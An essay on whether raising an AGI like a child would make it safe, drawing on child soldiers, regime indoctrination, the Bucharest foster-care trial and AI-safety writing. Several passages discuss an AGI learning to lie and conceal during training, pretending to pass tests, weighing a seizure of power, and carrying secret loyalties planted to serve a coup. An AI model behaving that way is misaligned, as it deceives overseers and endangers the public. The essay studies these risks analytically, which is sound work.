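# Indoctrinated children and the case for raising an AGI: what child soldiers, cults and extremist regimes show about upbringing and harmful values

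## What the cases are and what they are said to show

Armed groups, cults and extremist governments have often tried to bring children up in their own beliefs, and some of those children have gone on to hate or kill the people their teachers called enemies. Well-known cases include the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel force from Uganda that filled its ranks with abducted children, and the schools of Nazi Germany. Psychologists, economists and political scientists study such cases to learn how people acquire their values. The cases also come up in a debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to learn and do nearly any intellectual task a person can. Some people hope to make an AGI safe by raising it much as parents raise a child. Indoctrinated children seem to support that hope, because they suggest that the care, teaching, punishment and company others provide can determine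 what a young learner comes to want. They also suggest a danger, since the people who raise an AGI may have bad values or do the job badly.

The reasoning runs in four steps.

1. Some children whom violent groups raise come to hold violent values.
2. The upbringing caused this.
3. Raising an AGI like a child would shape its values in the same way.
4. So the safety of such an AGI depends on whoever raises it.

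Step 1 is hard to confirm by observation because observers mostly see conduct, and a child can march, chant and shoot without caring about the cause. Researchers therefore disagree over whether armed groups change what children want or only what they do. The lives of former child soldiers are useful evidence here because the commander is no longer present. Step 1 also says only that "some" children are changed, so a handful of converts among thousands of captives would make it true but would be poor evidence for the power of upbringing.

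Step 2 is a causal claim, and the objection to it is that upbringing has less lasting effect than it seems to. Violent parents pass on genes as well as lessons, groups and recruits choose each other, and an influence that is strong at fifteen may have faded by thirty. Research on regime schooling, cults and extremist families bears mainly on this step.

Step 3 extends the argument from children to machines, and the dispute is over what a child contributes to its own upbringing. If children absorb values only because they are born with certain needs and pleasures, an AGI without those might not absorb values. Present AI models are also relevant here because they are the only artificial learners anyone can examine.

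On a weak reading, step 4 says that the raiser is one of several influences on an AGI's safety. On a strong reading, it says that an AGI is only as safe as its raiser's values and competence. Optimists can accept the weak reading and reply that people should choose the raiser well. But their conclusion also requires the premise that kind upbringing reliably produces kind adults, which is not among the four steps. That premise does not follow even if cruel upbringing can produce cruel adults, and no amount of evidence about child soldiers could establish it.

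### Child soldiers, indoctrination and radicalization

The official definition of "child soldier" is broad. The Paris Principles of 2007, an international standard that more than a hundred states have endorsed, cover "any person below 18 years of age" whom an armed force or group has recruited or used "in any capacity". According to the United Nations' *Child Recruitment and Use*, this includes cooks, porters, spies and children whom soldiers exploit sexually, as well as fighters. UNICEF's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Principles gives the youngest age as six. The term therefore covers both a six-year-old porter and a seventeen-year-old gunman, though nobody would expect them to have the same values.

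In the late nineteenth century, "indoctrination" was another word for education, and it took on its sinister sense after the First World War, according to *Varieties of Indoctrination* (2024), by the political scientists Neundorf, Nazrullaeva and colleagues. They define it as a deliberate, regime-led process of forming citizens who support the regime's values, comply with it voluntarily and stay loyal in a crisis. By this definition, democracies also indoctrinate, for instance when schools teach tolerance and the habit of voting.

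Philosophers have mostly looked for a definition that separates indoctrination from ordinary teaching. 1000-Word Philosophy's introductory essay *Indoctrination* (2022) groups their theories by whether they define it by its content (the teacher teaches an ideology), its method or its outcome. *Indoctrination and Social Context* (2017) gives an account based largely on outcome, in which indoctrination consists in people with authority helping to produce or reinforce closed-mindedness. Judges have preferred to define it by method. In *In the matter of an application by JR87 and another* (2025), the UK Supreme Court held that a state pursues the aim of indoctrination when it conveys knowledge in a way that is not "objective, critical, and pluralistic". That case concerned Christian religious education at a Belfast primary school, a very different setting from a rebel camp.

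None of these tests clearly separates indoctrination from teaching. *The limits of indoctrination talk* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, points out that teaching itself develops the open-minded reasoning people are supposed to use to judge it, and that even bare classroom walls shape pupils' sensibilities. Whoever does the raising therefore cannot avoid the problem by declining to teach.

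For the argument about AGI, indoctrination can be defined fairly narrowly as teaching meant to fix beliefs and loyalties while shutting out doubt and rival views. This definition covers the method and intention of the teaching, whether or not it succeeds. In everyday speech, an "indoctrinated child" is one on whom the teaching worked, so that usage assumes the success that is in dispute. Neundorf and colleagues also distinguish the attempt to indoctrinate from its effectiveness, which they say researchers have seldom tested.

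Radicalization is a change in a person that can happen with or without a teacher. *Notice, check, share (accessible)* (2026), British government guidance for teachers, doctors and council staff, defines it as "the process of a person legitimising support for, or use of, terrorist violence". Much of the violence around child soldiers and wartime schoolchildren was not terrorism, so their cases need a slightly broader definition, in which a person comes to accept violence for a political or religious cause. The government's *Prevent duty toolkit for local authorities (accessible)* adds that "there is no single track to being radicalised" and that most people who commit terrorism offences act of their own agency. So a teenager can radicalize without being indoctrinated. The Belfast schoolgirl's teachers could also pursue indoctrination, in the court's sense, without radicalizing anyone.

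### What the United Nations counts

The most recent figures on child recruitment come from the UN Secretary-General's annual report, *Children and armed conflict* (2026). UN monitors verified that armed forces and groups recruited and used 6,607 children, and that parties to conflict abducted 5,129. The totals cover 23 conflict situations, according to *UN Secretary-General Releases Record-Breaking Number of Children Affected by Grave Violations* (2026), a press release from the campaigning network Watchlist. The totals overlap because armed groups often abduct children to recruit them.

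These counts cover cases verified in 2025, including some earlier incidents that monitors could confirm only that year. The United Nations says they fall short of the full scale because monitors cannot reach many of the places concerned. Its *Summary of the Annual Report on Children and Armed Conflict* (2025) gives a figure of 7,402 for 2024, so the verified number fell by about 11 percent in a year. Over the same period, funding cuts and the withdrawal of peacekeepers, including from part of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, left the organisation less able to verify cases, so the drop could mean that recruitment fell or that monitors saw less of it. UNICEF puts the verified total from 2005 to 2020 at 77,000 children and considers the true number likely to be much higher.

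The children's roles varied considerably by country. The table lists five countries for which the United Nations reports how many children served in combat.

| Country, 2025 | Children recruited and used | In combat roles | Share in combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 204 | 62 | 30% |
| Central African Republic | 234 | 65 | 28% |
| Colombia | 371 | 57 | 15% |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 1,397 | 421 | 30% |
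| Haiti | 892 | 378 | 42% |

Overall, just under a third of these children had a verified part in combat, which matters for anyone who cites child soldiers as people with violent values. The total measures how many children armed groups got hold of. Monitors do not count how many of them came to share the group's aims.

### Three kinds of exposure

Discussions of indoctrinated children tend not to distinguish between three situations, which differ in when the group began to influence the child and who shaped the child before that.

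A child born into a cult, an extremist family or a rebel camp gets its whole upbringing from the group, including its first words, the adults who feed it, its playmates and its idea of what is normal. The child has no earlier loyalties that could get in the way or that it could return to.

Abduction in late childhood or adolescence provides only indirect evidence about upbringing. According to the United Nations, armed men with guns and knives in Western Equatoria, South Sudan, seized seven boys aged 15 to 17 on their way home, made them put on uniforms and forced them to join. One escaped and went back to his family. Other people had already been raising these boys for fifteen years or more. If a boy like this had come to believe in his captors' cause, the change would in one respect be more impressive than in a child born to it, because it would have had to overcome an existing character.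 It would still be evidence about what captivity does to a teenager whose character had already formed.

Some teenagers join through friends or strangers on the internet. The United Nations voices concern about recruitment through social media in Colombia, and its general account of child recruitment lists motives that have little to do with force, such as escaping poverty, defending a community and revenge. In these cases the young person's own inclinations are much of the reason he joins. The recruiter may never meet him, and the parents who raised him may not know he is being recruited.

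Official figures are not broken down this way, but they give some hints. In Colombia, monitors verified that 371 children had been recruited, but only 13 had been abducted for that purpose. In Haiti the numbers were 892 and 39, and in the Democratic Republic of the Congo 1,397 and 508. Some abductions may have gone unverified, so the gaps do not prove that the other children joined freely, but they do suggest that children become soldiers in very different ways from one war to the next. The violations the UN monitors do not include being born into an armed group. That exposure matters most for the AGI argument, because a developer who trains an AGI from scratch does not take it over from an earlier family.

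School under an extremist regime doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. It begins early and reaches nearly everyone, but pupils go home each day to parents who may disagree with the teacher.

### Values, obedience and selection effects

Here, a person's values are what they want for its own sake and act on when no one is watching. Obedience is doing what someone else wants to avoid the consequences of refusing. The United Nations reports that government soldiers in Kachin State, Myanmar, abducted two 15-year-old boys from their village and used them as guides when a rival force attacked the soldiers' base. The boys escaped after five days. They had served the army, but nothing in the episode suggests that they wanted it to win.

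Most cases are harder to interpret. A boy who passes up a chance to escape may be devoted to the group, but he may also have no home left or have seen what happened to the last boy who tried. A girl who does escape may keep the group's hatreds for years. What people say is not much more reliable, because indoctrination also teaches them which beliefs to display in public, as Neundorf and colleagues note. The most informative evidence comes from situations where people have a real choice and the group can no longer reward or punish them. Similarly, a machine that behaves well under supervision may have good values or may only be complying.

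A selection effect looks like influence but arises because the people a researcher compares already differed. Suppose an armed group abducts a hundred boys, twenty of whom already enjoy fighting. Life in the group changes none of the boys, but within a year seventy of the other eighty escape, while the twenty eager fighters stay. A researcher who then visits the camp finds that twenty of the thirty remaining boys are eager fighters, and might conclude that the group had made two in three boys violent.

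Selection can also affect who joins a group, as when a teenager who already despises a minority looks for a forum that agrees with him. It can hide a real influence as well as create the appearance of one. If the most devoted fighters die in battle, the survivors will make the group look less persuasive than it was. Researchers try to avoid these problems with natural experiments, in which events expose some people and not others almost at random. Such experiments are scarce, and they tend to involve schools and abductions rather than children born into cults.

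### Innate drives and brain-like AGI

These cases concern what other people do to a child, but a child is also born with innate drives, which are sources of reward and distress such as attachment to a carer and the wish to be admired. These drives are far simpler than values. No one is born believing in a cause or in fairness, but a boy who craves a commander's admiration may come to want what the commander wants. If he had craved a kind teacher's admiration instead, he might have come to want different things. On this view, values come from drives and experience together, and upbringing shapes values by supplying experiences that the drives respond to. The same applies to brain-like AGI, a possible future AGI that would learn and be motivated by the same kinds of algorithm as the human brain. The comparison with a child is more natural for this kind of AGI than for any other machine people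 might build. It is still incomplete, because an engineer could copy the way the brain learns and leave out the drives that make a child care what its parents think. Someone would have to work out what those drives are and build them in.

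## The view that a well-raised AGI would be safe

The idea of raising a machine goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed it as a way to achieve intelligence, not safety. Turing (1950) wanted a computer that could pass for a person in conversation, and estimated that writing the program by hand might take sixty people fifty years. It seemed quicker to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", which would make the child program fairly easy to write. He expected educating it to take about as much work as educating a human child. An experimenter could teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then change the design and try again.

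Rewards and punishments would be only part of this education, because each one carries so little information. In Turing's example, a child who had to guess the words of a poem, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before finding them. The teacher would also need some language for telling the machine things. Turing's paper does not discuss whether such a machine would turn out kind. Later writers did, and they applied the same scheme, a simple starting program followed by an education, to the machine's values.

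### The argument of *Safe Baby AGI*

*Safe Baby AGI* (Bieger, Thórisson and Wang, 2015) responds to people who wanted to slow or stop AGI research until theorists could guarantee its safety. The paper argues that no such guarantee is possible, because an AGI has to cope with situations its designers did not foresee. It must therefore keep changing as it learns, and its behaviour will depend on its experience as well as its code. Even someone with the full source code could not predict its behaviour far ahead. This argument goes a little too far, since a programmer can prove some things about a learning program whatever it learns, such as that it never writes to a certain file. But proving that it will treat people well is much harder, because treating people well is hard even to define.

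They then argue that an AGI starts out ignorant and weak, with no experience and only the computing power its developers have given it. At that stage it could not charm its guards into releasing it or hide how clever it is. People who doubt that anyone could keep an AGI confined usually imagine a brilliant one that can do these things. The developers should also find it easy to notice if it began to improve itself radically, gather resources or learn about warfare. They add that even in the most extreme predictions, an AGI does not go from harmless to world-threatening in a single step, so people would have a chance to intervene.

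During this stage the developers choose what the AGI experiences. They can train it to get things done peacefully, on the reasoning that an AI is unlikely to consider using skills it has never had. They can also teach it the risks of aggression and the value of relationships, and stop its development whenever they are no longer comfortable. Bieger and colleagues conclude that a proper education is the best hope of a safe AGI, which only compares education with the alternatives. They reject proof as impossible, and they doubt that anyone could write human values directly into a program, since people cannot state their own values in enough detail.

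They also respond to the fear that any sufficiently intelligent AGI would come to see humans as rivals and try to destroy them. They argue that a real AGI would have limited time and many goals, so the thought might never occur to it, or it might see people as useful partners. If it did consider seizing power, it would know that a failed attempt could lead to its own destruction. This last point is reassuring about a young AGI but much less so about a powerful one, which would have less reason to expect failure.

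### Moral stages, good parents and training text

Bieger and colleagues suggest guiding an AGI through stages of moral development, an idea they take from the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj. Goertzel and Bugaj presented their paper in 2008 at a workshop of AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence. They drew on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of logical moral judgment and the psychologist Carol Gilligan's theory of empathy. In *AGI, Ethics, Cognitive Synergy and Ethical Synergy* (2009), Goertzel wrote that an AGI reaches the mature stage only by deeply integrating logical judgment and empathy. He later added habit, memory of similar situations and a readiness to notice when a moral question has come up. On this account, an AGI that had only learned to recite moral rules would still be immature.

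Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, describe how such teaching might begin. In a shared game world, human players would reward or reproach characters controlled by an AGI and explain why. Goertzel and Pitt agree that nobody can guarantee a friendly AGI and aim only to improve the odds. They also do not want to copy a human child. They argue that human empathy has its roots in a baby's physical contact with its parents, which a chat program or metal robot would lack, and that people often abuse great power. They would also design the AGI with explicit, fairly stable goals rather than rely on upbringing alone.

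In a later video, *How to be a good parent to artificial intelligence*, Goertzel compares the method with family life. His four children picked up their parents' values mostly by spending time with them and seeing how they reacted to things. One son became a Sufi Muslim, unlike his father, but remained compassionate and scholarly. An AI that worked and played beside people and had a basic desire to imitate them might absorb values in the same way. The example is weak evidence for the effect of upbringing, since the son also inherited Goertzel's genes.

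Scott Viteri gives the boldest version of this view in an online forum post, *Nature < Nurture for AIs*. Viteri argues that for a sufficiently capable AI, nurture (the training data and training procedure) matters more than nature (the hardware, the learning algorithm and the type of network), partly because neural networks that work well tend to arrive at similar concepts. Since values are built out of concepts, the same pressure to work well should make values similar too. Viteri thinks that even octopuses would have fairly human values by the time they had built a civilisation able to invent modern AI, because they would have had to learn to cooperate on an enormous scale.

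Viteri says the job of safety researchers is to be "good parents" who see that an AI gains wisdom before power. The argument sounds as if capable minds become decent whoever raises them, which would leave parents little to do. But Viteri holds that the pressure towards decency acts too slowly, so an AI may become smart before it becomes wise and could destroy people in the meantime.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that Viteri had never said what kind of AI would be raised. A loving family would have no effect on a rock. A chess program that searched the house for a board and then played against itself for ten years would not have had a childhood, even though it lived in the same home as the children. Children play with each other because they want to, so a human-like childhood requires something human-like in the learner. Byrnes also argued that an AI that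 worked exactly like the brain of a sociopath, a person without guilt or concern for others, would presumably grow into an adult sociopath even in a loving home. Viteri accepted this and narrowed the claim, saying that nurture matters more than nature only above some level of competence, which nobody has yet identified.

Viteri's narrower claim covers only AGIs that are already fairly capable. This fits badly with the proposal in *Safe Baby AGI*, where Bieger and colleagues need education to work while the AGI is still weak. If an AGI reaches the required level of capability only after the baby stage, developers could do their most careful teaching when it has little effect.

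*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first train such a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and only afterwards train it to behave well. Aydin and colleagues think this makes its good behaviour superficial and easy for a cunning user to get round. They would rewrite the training text as the experience of a single "I", using existing models because there is so much text. This "I" would mention that it was reading *Moby-Dick* today before the novel began, and would hear about kindness from a grandfather. Simple definitions of honesty would come early, historical cases of corruption later, and hard ethical dilemmas last. Aydin and colleagues hope that a model which learned its knowledge, skills and values together could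 not easily lose the values alone. The paper reports no experiment. "Raising" here means choosing what a model reads.

The view still has supporters in 2026. *Formal Raising* (2026) traces it from Turing to Aydin and colleagues, and treats intelligence as "the outcome of a structured developmental process" without asking engineers to imitate childhood literally. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) draws more directly on family life and recommends "autonomy-supporting parenting". Developers would begin with strong guidance, then gradually let the AGI make its own decisions, starting in limited areas, while maintaining the relationship through dialogue and negotiation. They would want the AGI to hold its values as its own rather than merely comply. The paper acknowledges that this reverses the usual advice to increase alignment as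 AI develops. Loosening control in this way would be reasonable only if the early guidance had worked, because the AGI would be becoming more able to do harm at the same time.

### If upbringing can make a child cruel

Supporters can cite indoctrinated children to argue that if a bad upbringing can make a child cruel, a good one should be able to make an AGI kind. An article in Quartz uses this argument when it notes that "our parenting helps shape luminaries and tyrants" and concludes that people should teach AI right from wrong as they teach children.

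But Byrnes's comments to Viteri suggest that parenting works much like food, in that hunger can stunt a child's growth while extra food will not turn a well-fed child into a giant. In Byrnes's reading of twin and adoption research, personality depends a good deal on genes and very little on how parents behave, except in cases of flagrant abuse and neglect. Life in an armed group surely falls within that exception, so its effects on children are a poor guide to what an excellent home would add to an ordinary one.

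The standard of success is also different. An armed group does well if enough of its captives fight, and it can tolerate some who merely obey and others who run away. Someone raising an AGI needs it to stay kind in situations no teacher foresaw, and one failure might be a catastrophe. Aydin and colleagues note that developers can accidentally make a current model less safe while training it further for a legitimate purpose, which is a further hint that harm is easier to instill.

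However, armed groups often have to kidnap children to recruit them, which suggests that most children do not take readily to killing, and most people from ordinary homes never kill anyone. Kindness may therefore come fairly easily to humans, but that would help the people raising an AGI only if the AGI shared whatever makes kindness easy for a child.

I think a better reply is that a developer can experiment in ways a parent cannot. In the discussion under Stuart Armstrong's *The challenges of bringing up AIs* (2012), one commenter asked how supporters answer the objection that people have no particularly reliable process for producing good children. Another replied that ethics committees limit the search for one. Nobody may raise a thousand children in a thousand ways to see which turn out best. A developer could do roughly that with copies of an AGI, much as Turing proposed, and keep the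 method that worked. So the poor record of human parents does not settle whether an AGI could be raised well. But the developer would have to recognise which copies were kind, and selecting those that passed a test would also keep any that had learned to pretend.

### What the view takes for granted

The people raising an AGI must be able to see what it has learned. Turing expected this to be difficult, because the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Armstrong lists four things that might be happening when an AGI responds well to its upbringing, all of which could look the same to the people raising it. The AGI may be learning to be friendly, or learning to lie and conceal. It may behave quite differently once it leaves its training environment. Or it may have formed the wrong idea of what counts as "human" or "suffering",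 because its teachers didn't think to explain something that was obvious to them.

Goertzel replied to Armstrong that supporters were relying on knowledge of particular designs, not on a vague likeness to children. In OpenCog, Goertzel's own AGI project, the goals are explicit items in the program's memory, and developers can inspect the links between those goals and the program's actions. Goertzel conceded that this would be easier for a young system doing simple things than for a complex one. Another commenter thought that inspection might well catch a young AGI in a lie but would not deal with the other two dangers. The commenter gave the example of a tank-spotting program whose training photographs showed tanks only on cloudy days. It did well on those photographs but failed in the outside world, and a developer who watched it during training would have seen nothing wrong.

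The AGI must also stay weak long enough for the teaching to take effect. Bieger and colleagues wrote that an AI could acquire vast knowledge once it could read and had access to the internet, and they wanted developers to prevent such leaps. Developers of language models have done almost the opposite, training a model on an enormous quantity of text first and turning to its behaviour when it already has most of its abilities. Aydin and colleagues' proposal is partly an attempt to put the values into that initial text, since the model has no earlier stage of ignorance in which to learn them. Goertzel and Pitt would instead slow down the early stages of an AGI's self-improvement and keep people closely involved. This requires an AGI with a strong built-in motive to consult others, and developers who will accept slower progress.

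Finally, the people raising the AGI must mean well and know what they are doing. Bieger and colleagues say in their introduction that they will not discuss danger from human misuse. This is a large omission, because their hope for a safe AGI rests on developers' great influence over it while it is young, and developers who wanted a cruel AGI would have the same influence.

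## The view that a raised AGI is only as safe as whoever raises it

The influence that Bieger and colleagues attribute to developers can also support a gloomier conclusion, that an AGI is only as safe as whoever raises it. According to this dependence argument, if an AGI gets its values from its upbringing, a fault in the upbringing becomes a fault in the AGI, which has no other source of values that might correct it.

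An AGI's upbringing could fail because the raisers have bad values, because well-meaning raisers do the job badly, or because somebody else undoes their work. Each kind of failure needs its own remedy. Careful hiring might keep a would-be dictator off the team, but it wouldn't fix a well-meaning team's poor method or stop a thief from copying and retraining the AGI.

Children can turn out better than their parents, contrary to what the phrase "only as safe as" implies. Sarah and Angelina Grimké grew up in a slaveholding family in South Carolina and became leading campaigners against slavery. But the sisters also met people outside their family, including Quakers in Philadelphia. A developer who controlled everything a young AGI experienced could keep it from encountering such outside influences. The dependence argument is therefore strongest under the close control that *Safe Baby AGI* recommends.

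### Raisers with bad values

Sky Croeser, a scholar of internet studies, and Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist, made an early version of the argument in *Theories of Parenting and Their Application to Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They complain that journalists constantly compare AI to the killer machines of the *Terminator* films, while almost nobody considers that "AI will be dangerous because we fail at parenting it". They use "parenting" broadly enough to cover even a simple program that sorts pictures into categories, because its developers train it, see how it does and train it again. They think it possible but improbable that a powerful AI will disempower humanity, so they are mostly concerned with more ordinary harms such as prejudice.

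Few of the people in their account intend harm. Children who see racism or violence may learn to repeat it unless an adult helps them understand it, and the writing and pictures that developers collect for training have the same flaws as the world they come from. Croeser and Eckersley think developers who lead secure and privileged lives find this easy to forget. They also object to what drives the institutions that build AI, including the needs of advertising businesses, the pressure to publish and win grants, and military research. A developer who is a thoughtful parent could still be employed to raise an AGI that keeps people looking at advertisements.

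*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, is about people who would deliberately use AI to seize power. They point out that anyone seizing power needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the offices running, and that a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do this work would remove the need for human helpers, who might refuse. Such systems might be openly loyal to a head of state or the head of a company. They might also have what Davidson and colleagues call secret loyalties, appearing to serve their users or the public while working for one person or a small group.

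A senior employee of an AI company might plant such a loyalty during training. If AI systems then did most of the work of designing their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, and it might spread into several countries' armed forces before anyone discovered it. This is the most alarming form of the dependence argument, because a single dishonest raiser could corrupt a whole line of AGIs that everyone else had tried to raise well.

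However, a secretly loyal AI may obey its master without sharing the master's values. An AGI with firm values of its own might refuse to take part in a coup, just as a decent soldier might. A good upbringing could therefore protect against some bad leaders, provided they did not raise the AGI themselves.

### Good intentions and poor care in Bucharest

An upbringing can do harm even when nobody wishes the child ill. The best experimental evidence comes from Romania, where parents had abandoned many babies to state institutions. The institutions provided food and shelter but had too few staff to give the children much individual care. The staff were not teaching the children to serve a cause or hate an enemy.

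The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, randomly assigned 136 of these children, whose average age was 22 months, to two groups of 68. One group went to foster families that the project trained and supported. The other received the usual care, which in most cases meant a longer stay in an institution. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should not have differed systematically in their genes or early histories.

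Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015), in *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys*, assessed 95 of the 136 children when they were nearly thirteen, along with 50 who had never lived in an institution. They measured callous-unemotional traits, which are a lack of guilt, empathy and concern for others. These traits make later aggression and crime more likely, although many children who have them do not become psychopaths. The children who had started life in institutions had significantly higher levels of the traits. Among the boys, those assigned to foster care had significantly lower levels than those assigned to the usual care.

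The results for boys and girls together were less clear. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* (Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on children who grow up away from their parents, reports that the foster care and usual care groups in the trial did not differ significantly on the full range of scores. But children in usual care were 7.20 times more likely to score above a cut-off for high callous-unemotional traits. Foster care may have prevented extreme callousness in a few children and made little difference to the rest. The figure of 7.20 is probably imprecise, because so few children in a sample of 95 score that high. Foster care had a stronger effect on boys than on girls, and nobody has firmly established why.

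The children's caregivers gave the scores, and a foster parent may judge a child more kindly than an overworked staff member would. But many children in the usual care group also moved to families later, which would have made the groups more alike and the benefit of foster care harder to see. At sixteen, the foster children also did better than the usual care group on a related measure, irritability, according to *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents*.

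The trial also hints at which part of good care mattered. The researchers had watched the children with their caregivers at about three and a half. In boys, the caregiver's response to the child's distress statistically accounted for the effect of foster care on callousness, but the caregiver's warmth did not. This evidence is weaker than the main result, because the project assigned children to homes at random but could not control how responsive the caregivers were.

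If this is right, it is a problem for anyone planning to raise an AGI. Most people who wanted to prevent callousness would probably have recommended warmth, and they could have given plenty of it while neglecting what the boys needed more. Teaching kindness directly isn't sure to work either. Pasalich and colleagues describe another randomized trial, in which teenagers in American foster care took a six-week course in compassion. Afterwards they rated themselves no less callous than teenagers still waiting for the course. The course was short and self-ratings are not ideal evidence, but the teachers had good intentions and a sensible plan and still did not measurably reduce callousness.

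The same foster homes seem to have helped one sex more than the other. This is a further warning, because an AGI would differ from both boys and girls far more than they differ from each other.

The Bucharest study also gives optimists some experimental evidence that better care can make some children less callous, which is roughly what they hope to do for an AGI. But the boys who improved had started in severe deprivation, so their improvement shows only the benefit of ending neglect.

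### Outsiders who undo good work

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and within a day users had it posting racist messages. Croeser and Eckersley cite Tay as an example of a machine that picked up the prejudices around it, as a child might. The comparison overstates what Tay learned, since it had no values to begin with and posted some of its worst messages because users had told it to repeat their words. Still, strangers quickly got Tay to behave in ways Microsoft had not intended.

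A developer could prevent what happened to Tay by not letting an AGI learn from the public, but protecting the AGI's files would be harder. A stranger who wants to corrupt an adult has to start with that adult's existing character and memories, and can make only one attempt at a time. Someone who stole a copy of an AGI could keep retraining it in private until it did what they wanted, starting again from a fresh copy after each failure. A company's new owners could also legally retrain an AGI that the previous owners had raised with great care.

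Croeser and Eckersley point out that children who learn a lesson remain mostly or entirely the same people, whereas retraining a model may discard its earlier memories and experiences. They raise this as a question about how people ought to treat an AI that might be conscious. It also matters for safety, because anyone with the model's files can erase its upbringing by retraining it, so the upbringing is only as reliable as the security around those files.

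### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how these risks combine. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that the people running an AGI project mean well. If they do, there is a 0.8 chance that they raise the AGI competently. If they manage that, there is a 0.9 chance that no outsider undoes their work. The project's chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.65, so it fails more than a third of the time even though each step is likely to go well.

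If five such projects succeed or fail independently, the probability that all five succeed is 0.65 to the fifth power, or about 0.12. To raise that to 0.9, each project would need a 0.98 chance of success, or about 0.993 for each of the three requirements.

Real projects would not be independent, because developers read the same research, hire from the same universities and copy each other's methods. Suppose all five projects use the same method of upbringing, which has a 0.8 chance of working for all of them and otherwise works for none, while their intentions and security still vary. The next table compares this case with full independence and with the opposite extreme, in which the projects all succeed or fail together.

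| Link between the five projects (invented numbers) | All five succeed | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.005 |
| Same method of upbringing | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Complete | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Correlation makes it more likely that all five projects succeed and also more likely that all five fail, so whether it helps depends on how much harm one badly raised AGI could do. If a single failure would be catastrophic, people need all five projects to succeed, and correlation improves the odds. If well-raised AGIs could contain a badly raised one, the main danger is that all five fail, and sharing a method raises that risk from about one in two hundred to one in five.

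This is a practical reason to care about Croeser and Eckersley's complaint that AI developers are too alike. They cite the AI researcher Anima Anandkumar, who argued that a lack of diversity makes developers more likely to miss a harm until the product is released. Developers with similar lives would tend to miss the same harms, so five projects would offer little more protection than one.

The example treats success as all or nothing, but a real AGI might be trustworthy in most matters and dangerous in a few. The numbers also don't measure the true risk. Someone who thought each requirement had a 0.99 chance of being met would get a 0.86 chance that all five projects succeed, and no one has the evidence to rule that out.

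### Two objections

Every method of making AI safe depends on the people who carry it out. A programmer can write down the wrong goal, and an auditor can take a bribe. So it may seem unfair to fault upbringing in particular for depending on whoever does the raising.

The usual reply is that upbringing also passes on values the raisers never stated and cannot inspect. If a programmer writes an explicit goal, a colleague can read it and object. Parents may tell their children to treat everyone alike, then lock the car doors whenever they drive through a poor neighbourhood. The children learn from both, but the parents never state the second lesson. An AGI that learned from its developers' conduct, or from text they had chosen, could pick up many such lessons.

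This reply works well when upbringing is compared with hand-written goals, but Bieger and colleagues doubt that anyone could write human values down in enough detail. Most of the remaining alternatives involve learning from human examples or human judgments, which can also transmit unstated values. The reply therefore gives little reason to choose another method over upbringing, though it does give a reason to examine what an AGI has learned, whatever the method. Unstated values can also be good, since decent parents pass on much that they could never put into words.

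Another objection is that human societies have always had cruel and incompetent parents and have survived them. Proponents of the dependence argument have a better reply to this one. Societies have millions of parents, whose mistakes differ and partly cancel out. A badly raised child also grows up among people about as strong and clever as he is, so police, neighbours and employers can prevent most of the damage he might do. None of these safeguards would apply to a single AGI with decisive power.

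Hereditary monarchies are a closer comparison, because they gave great power to one person raised by a few others. The Roman philosopher Seneca tutored the future emperor Nero and later wrote him a treatise on mercy. Nero went on to have his mother killed and eventually ordered Seneca to commit suicide. Ancient historians were hostile to Nero and may have exaggerated some of his crimes, and one emperor proves little about tutoring. But once Nero was in power, Rome had no good way to correct him short of revolt.

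This answer assumes that an AGI would have decisive power. If many AGIs of similar strength existed, they and the people using them might restrain a bad one, much as neighbours restrain a bad person. But developers would probably raise one AGI and then copy it. Even a million copies would share whatever was wrong with the original, so they might not restrain one another.

### Many raisers and outside checks

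There are two ways to avoid relying on a single raiser. In the first, separate organisations could each raise an AGI. This spreads power and allows good AGIs to restrain bad ones, but it also creates more chances for one to go wrong, which is why the probability that all succeed falls so quickly in the worked example. This approach makes sense only if people expect to survive an occasional failure.

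Many people could instead share in raising one AGI, but this helps against bad intent only if they have to agree on changes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of twenty employees independently has a one in a hundred chance of trying to plant a secret loyalty. The chance that at least one tries is about 18 percent, so if each can act alone, a larger team is more dangerous. If every change needs a second person's approval, the plotter has to deceive a colleague or find an accomplice.

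A larger team would not necessarily be more competent, because twenty people who all believed in warmth would have made the same mistake as one. Croeser and Eckersley want AI researchers to draw on theories of parenting, especially radical and queer ones, which are about nurturing children whose experiences and aims will differ from their parents'. They hope that describing AI training as nurture would also help make the field more diverse. As a minor example of what keeps other people out, they mention that two research assistants from outside computer science declined to edit the paper because of its formatting requirements. A more varied field might well catch more mistakes, but they present no evidence that these theories lead to kinder children or safer machines.

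Outside checks could reduce the risk more than most improvements to the upbringing itself. If an independent inspector catches nine in ten badly raised AGIs, and developers never release one that has failed inspection, the chance that a project in the worked example releases a bad AGI falls from 0.35 to about 0.035. The chance that none of five independent projects releases one rises from 0.11 to 0.84.

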